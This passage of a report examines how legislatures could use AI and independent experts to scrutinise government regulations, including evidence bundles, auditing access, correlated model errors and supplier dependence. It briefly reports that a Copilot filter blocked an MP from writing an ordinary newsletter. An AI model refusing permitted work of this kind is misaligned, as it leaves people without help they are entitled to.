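The Italian Senate's software for grouping similar amendments is one of the better-documented tools. IPU's *How AI helps Italian Senate manage amendments* explains that it works almost instantly, but staff still review the results. Sajeva et al. report that an older version worked well on short amendments with many words in common, but less well on long ones that made the same point in different words. They developed an alternative that uses a language model. Grouping amendments is easier than finding harmful ones, because the software needs no definition of harm.

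The lower house of the Italian parliament is testing a system that summarises amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Its developers can so far report only expected benefits, according to Apolitical's *Italy's Chamber of Deputies testing generative AI to help draft legislation*. Stokel-Walker reports that Estonia's prime minister encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI after a member of the public used it to find the flaw in the gambling law.

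In *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament*, Davies (2026), a senior House of Commons official, reports mixed results from using AI to help process members' written questions to ministers. Members had been submitting sometimes 500 or more a day, compared with a historical average of about 300. Staff tried AI for editing the questions and spotting duplicates. Searching for duplicates saved some time, but estimates of how much vary. The editing tool made less progress, so staff dropped it and reduced the number of rules they apply to questions.

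Davies has noticed that developers and users often describe the same project differently once it is over. To prevent this, she has drafted a plan for them to agree at the start on what problem they are solving and whether they need AI.

AI may also have caused some of the extra work. Written questions from both Houses doubled in 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026). The health department received 97% more questions. Unless it added staff or worked faster, it had about half as much time for each answer, so members who ask more questions may get worse answers.

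None of these results shows whether software helps a committee find more of the harmful measures. A parliament could test this by running the software on instruments from a past year and checking how highly it ranked those that ministers later had to correct or that courts struck down. The test would be inexpensive, but it would leave out faults that nobody noticed.

### Records that make a draft checkable

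Even a well-chosen measure is hard to check if the committee sees only the final text. Niu proposes that an AI system should attach an "evidence bundle" to any important draft, listing:

- the documents the system used;
- the documents its search found but excluded, with basic details and a standard reason for each exclusion;
- the passages it cut because the model could not take in any more text.

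Suppose the bundle for a rule on lorry drivers' breaks shows that the system found 200 submissions from haulage firms and 200 from drivers, then excluded 40 of the firms' submissions and 120 of the drivers'. If most of the 120 were copies of one letter, excluding them may be reasonable. If the system excluded them as irrelevant, the committee has good reason to ask the minister why, and its staff can spot the problem without reading all 400 submissions.

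The bundle lists only documents that the search found, so a report on the shortage of lorry parks might not appear in it. Niu would therefore also have departments record which collection of documents the system searched, and which version. An auditor could then search the same collection in other ways. Departments would have to keep these records for years.

Niu also wants reviewers to see the alternatives the system rejected. For the drivers' breaks, these might include 30 and 60 minutes, with the estimated deaths and costs for each. But a short list of weak alternatives could make the chosen rule look better than it is. Committee staff could ask for every option the system generated, or produce their own for comparison.

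A common objection to such proposals is that explanations can persuade people without being accurate. Niu warns that AI systems can write fluent text that is wrong, and that fluency makes readers less sceptical. In 2024 tests, Magesh and colleagues found false information in roughly 17% to 33% of answers from leading AI tools for legal research. Newer models may do much better, but a minister would still not know which explanations to distrust.

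Much of the evidence bundle avoids this problem because the surrounding software can record what the search did without relying on the model's explanation. The record can prove that the model received the report on lorry parks, but not that the report affected the rule. To test whether it did, an auditor could run the system several times with the report and several times without it. If the two sets of drafts were similar, the report probably made little difference.

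For high-stakes decisions, Niu also proposes that the software block approval until the official has asked for more evidence, inspected the sources or written down reasons. If writing reasons took 15 minutes, a minister with 500 measures a year would spend 125 hours on them, or about three working weeks. A minister could find that time, but a busy one could ask an AI system to write the reasons too. Niu doubts that companies under competitive pressure would add such delays on their own, and suggests that governments require them when they buy software. Niu does not test these proposals.

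### Experts who work for the legislature

Legislators also need people who can understand such records. The US Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and closed it in the 1990s during a Republican drive for smaller government. The office produced some 750 reports over 23 years, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Committee leaders requested the reports, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved them.

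That is about 33 reports a year, while agencies now send Congress about 3,000 rules a year. An office of this kind could not check rules one by one. It could be more useful examining the systems that draft them, since one report on a drafting tool could help legislators judge hundreds of rules.

The office cost $22 million a year when it closed, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to revive it (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025), which would have paid for a much smaller office.

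Congress already has a partial replacement. In 2019 its audit office, the GAO, set up a science and technology team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing". The NSCEB, a commission that Congress established to study biotechnology, has drafted a bill to make the team permanent. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would provide $13.4 million a year for ten years, less than the $16.5 million Google spent on lobbying in 2025. It would also require the team to tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it can analyse. In July 2026 the commission was still looking for members to sponsor this bill. A second draft, NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), would create an office for a congressional science and technology adviser.

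Germany never closed its equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI for parliament six months after ChatGPT launched. In Britain, the Hansard Society has proposed a Parliamentary Office for Statutory Instruments, whose staff would take over the analysis that several committees of the two Houses now do separately. A single office would have more resources and be easier for members to find.

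### Access to the government's systems

Experts can learn more by testing a system than by only reading its output. With access to a department's drafting software, an auditor could change one fact at a time and see how the rule changed. If the auditor doubled the number of small haulage firms and the estimated cost to small firms stayed the same, the auditor would have found an error that might affect hundreds of rules.

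O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the GAO and the inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within, are equipped for such work and what further powers they might need. They also ask whether one AI system could audit another without revealing secrets. For example, the auditing system might report to a committee that a military system had broken one of its rules, without describing the operation.

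They also ask whether government systems could automatically send updates to designated committees in real time. Such reports could reveal problems that nobody complains about, but a committee might receive too many to read. Suppose a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions a day, ten of them unlawful. Its reporting software flags nine of those ten, but also flags 1% of the lawful decisions. The committee would receive about 109 reports a day, about 100 of them false alarms.

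Weekly totals might be more useful, because a committee that saw refusals double in one region could ask why without reading individual cases. The law would have to specify what the system reports, because a department that could change the settings could also stop the reports. O'Keefe and colleagues present automatic reporting as a subject for research, so its costs and accuracy are still unknown.

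### A second opinion

Many legislatures get much of their information from the government they are supposed to check. When EU proposals are especially complex or important, 29 parliaments and chambers ask their own government for explanatory material, according to COSAC. Twenty-one consult outside experts, and 11 assign the proposal to specialist staff.

The lower house of the Dutch parliament has been experimenting with more independent analysis of certain EU proposals. Two academics assess a proposal's likely effects on the Netherlands at a very early stage, so that members do not have to rely only on the Commission's assessment. The experiment was still under way when COSAC asked about it.

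AI could make second opinions much cheaper. A legislature could run its own system to look for faults in every draft, or give the opposition parties money for one. The opposition has a motive to find and publish faults, but also to exaggerate them. Legislators at least know about that motive, which makes the advice easier to judge.

A minister could also pay officials to argue against each draft. Niu proposes a similar rule for AI systems, in which every important draft would come with a critique and a record of how the disagreement was settled. If each critique took an official one day, 80 measures a week would need 16 officials, while the 20 flagged by the sorting software would need only four. Officials who must object to everything will also object to good rules, so the minister would have to judge how strong each objection was.

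### When both sides use the same supplier

A second system adds much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. For example, if a department's system and the legislature's system both miss the same 20 of 100 serious faults, the legislature's system catches nothing that the department's missed.

| Overlap between the two systems' mistakes | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Only as much as chance would produce | 4 |
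| Ten faults that both always miss, and chance overlap among the rest | About 11 |
| Complete | 20 |

With complete overlap, the second system finds nothing new, but its agreement could make everyone more confident in a faulty rule.

This could easily happen if both branches bought the same model. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT, and the US Department of Transportation has planned to draft rules with Gemini. A legislature and a department in the same country could choose the same product without consulting each other.

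Legislatures could choose a different AI supplier from the government's, but different models may still make some of the same mistakes. To find out, legislatures could give both systems the same 100 drafts with known faults and count the faults that both missed. People could also read a random sample of the drafts without help from either system.

Suppliers can also affect scrutiny directly. Davies reports that a filter in Microsoft's Copilot, which blocks text that looks like political advocacy, stopped an MP from writing a newsletter. It might also stop members from drafting an attack on a government rule. Parliament was working with Microsoft to investigate the problem, and planned to have 1,000 active Copilot users by April 2027. It had paused the full rollout to check that the tool would not reveal confidential documents.

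At an IPU meeting in May 2026, one parliament said that two weeks earlier its supplier had switched off the model it was using. The parliament had to find, test and approve a replacement at short notice. If this happened to a committee with a 40-day limit for objecting to rules, it could lose much of that time. According to the IPU, officials at the meeting thought complete independence from suppliers was unrealistic, because isolated national models would probably cost more and work less well. They recommended that parliaments identify where they depend on suppliers and make sure they can move their work to another one.

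### Would legislators use the help?

The most serious objection is that capacity achieves nothing if legislators do not want to use it. Kosar points out that Congress could already expand its support agencies as much as it likes, but does not seem to want to. Voters often assume that Congress has too many staff, so few members are willing to argue for more. A majority can also abolish its own experts, as Congress did when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

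Procedure can also make extra capacity useless. If a House of Commons committee found three harmful instruments a week but ministers refused to schedule debates, most of those instruments would stay in force. De Vrieze, in *AI integration in lawmaking requires a parliamentary change process*, argues that parliaments need to change how they work as well as adopt new tools.

Better information can still help when the majority does nothing. Opposition members can publicize a fault, journalists can report it, and the minister may prefer to correct the rule before an election. Some members may also not object now only because they would need weeks to study a technical rule.

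A parliament could find out how much a lack of capacity matters by giving extra analysts to half of its committees, chosen at random. If those committees found more faults and got more rules changed than the others, lack of capacity was part of the problem. If they found more faults but objected no more often, more analysts would probably not help, and reformers should look at the timetable and members' reasons for staying silent.
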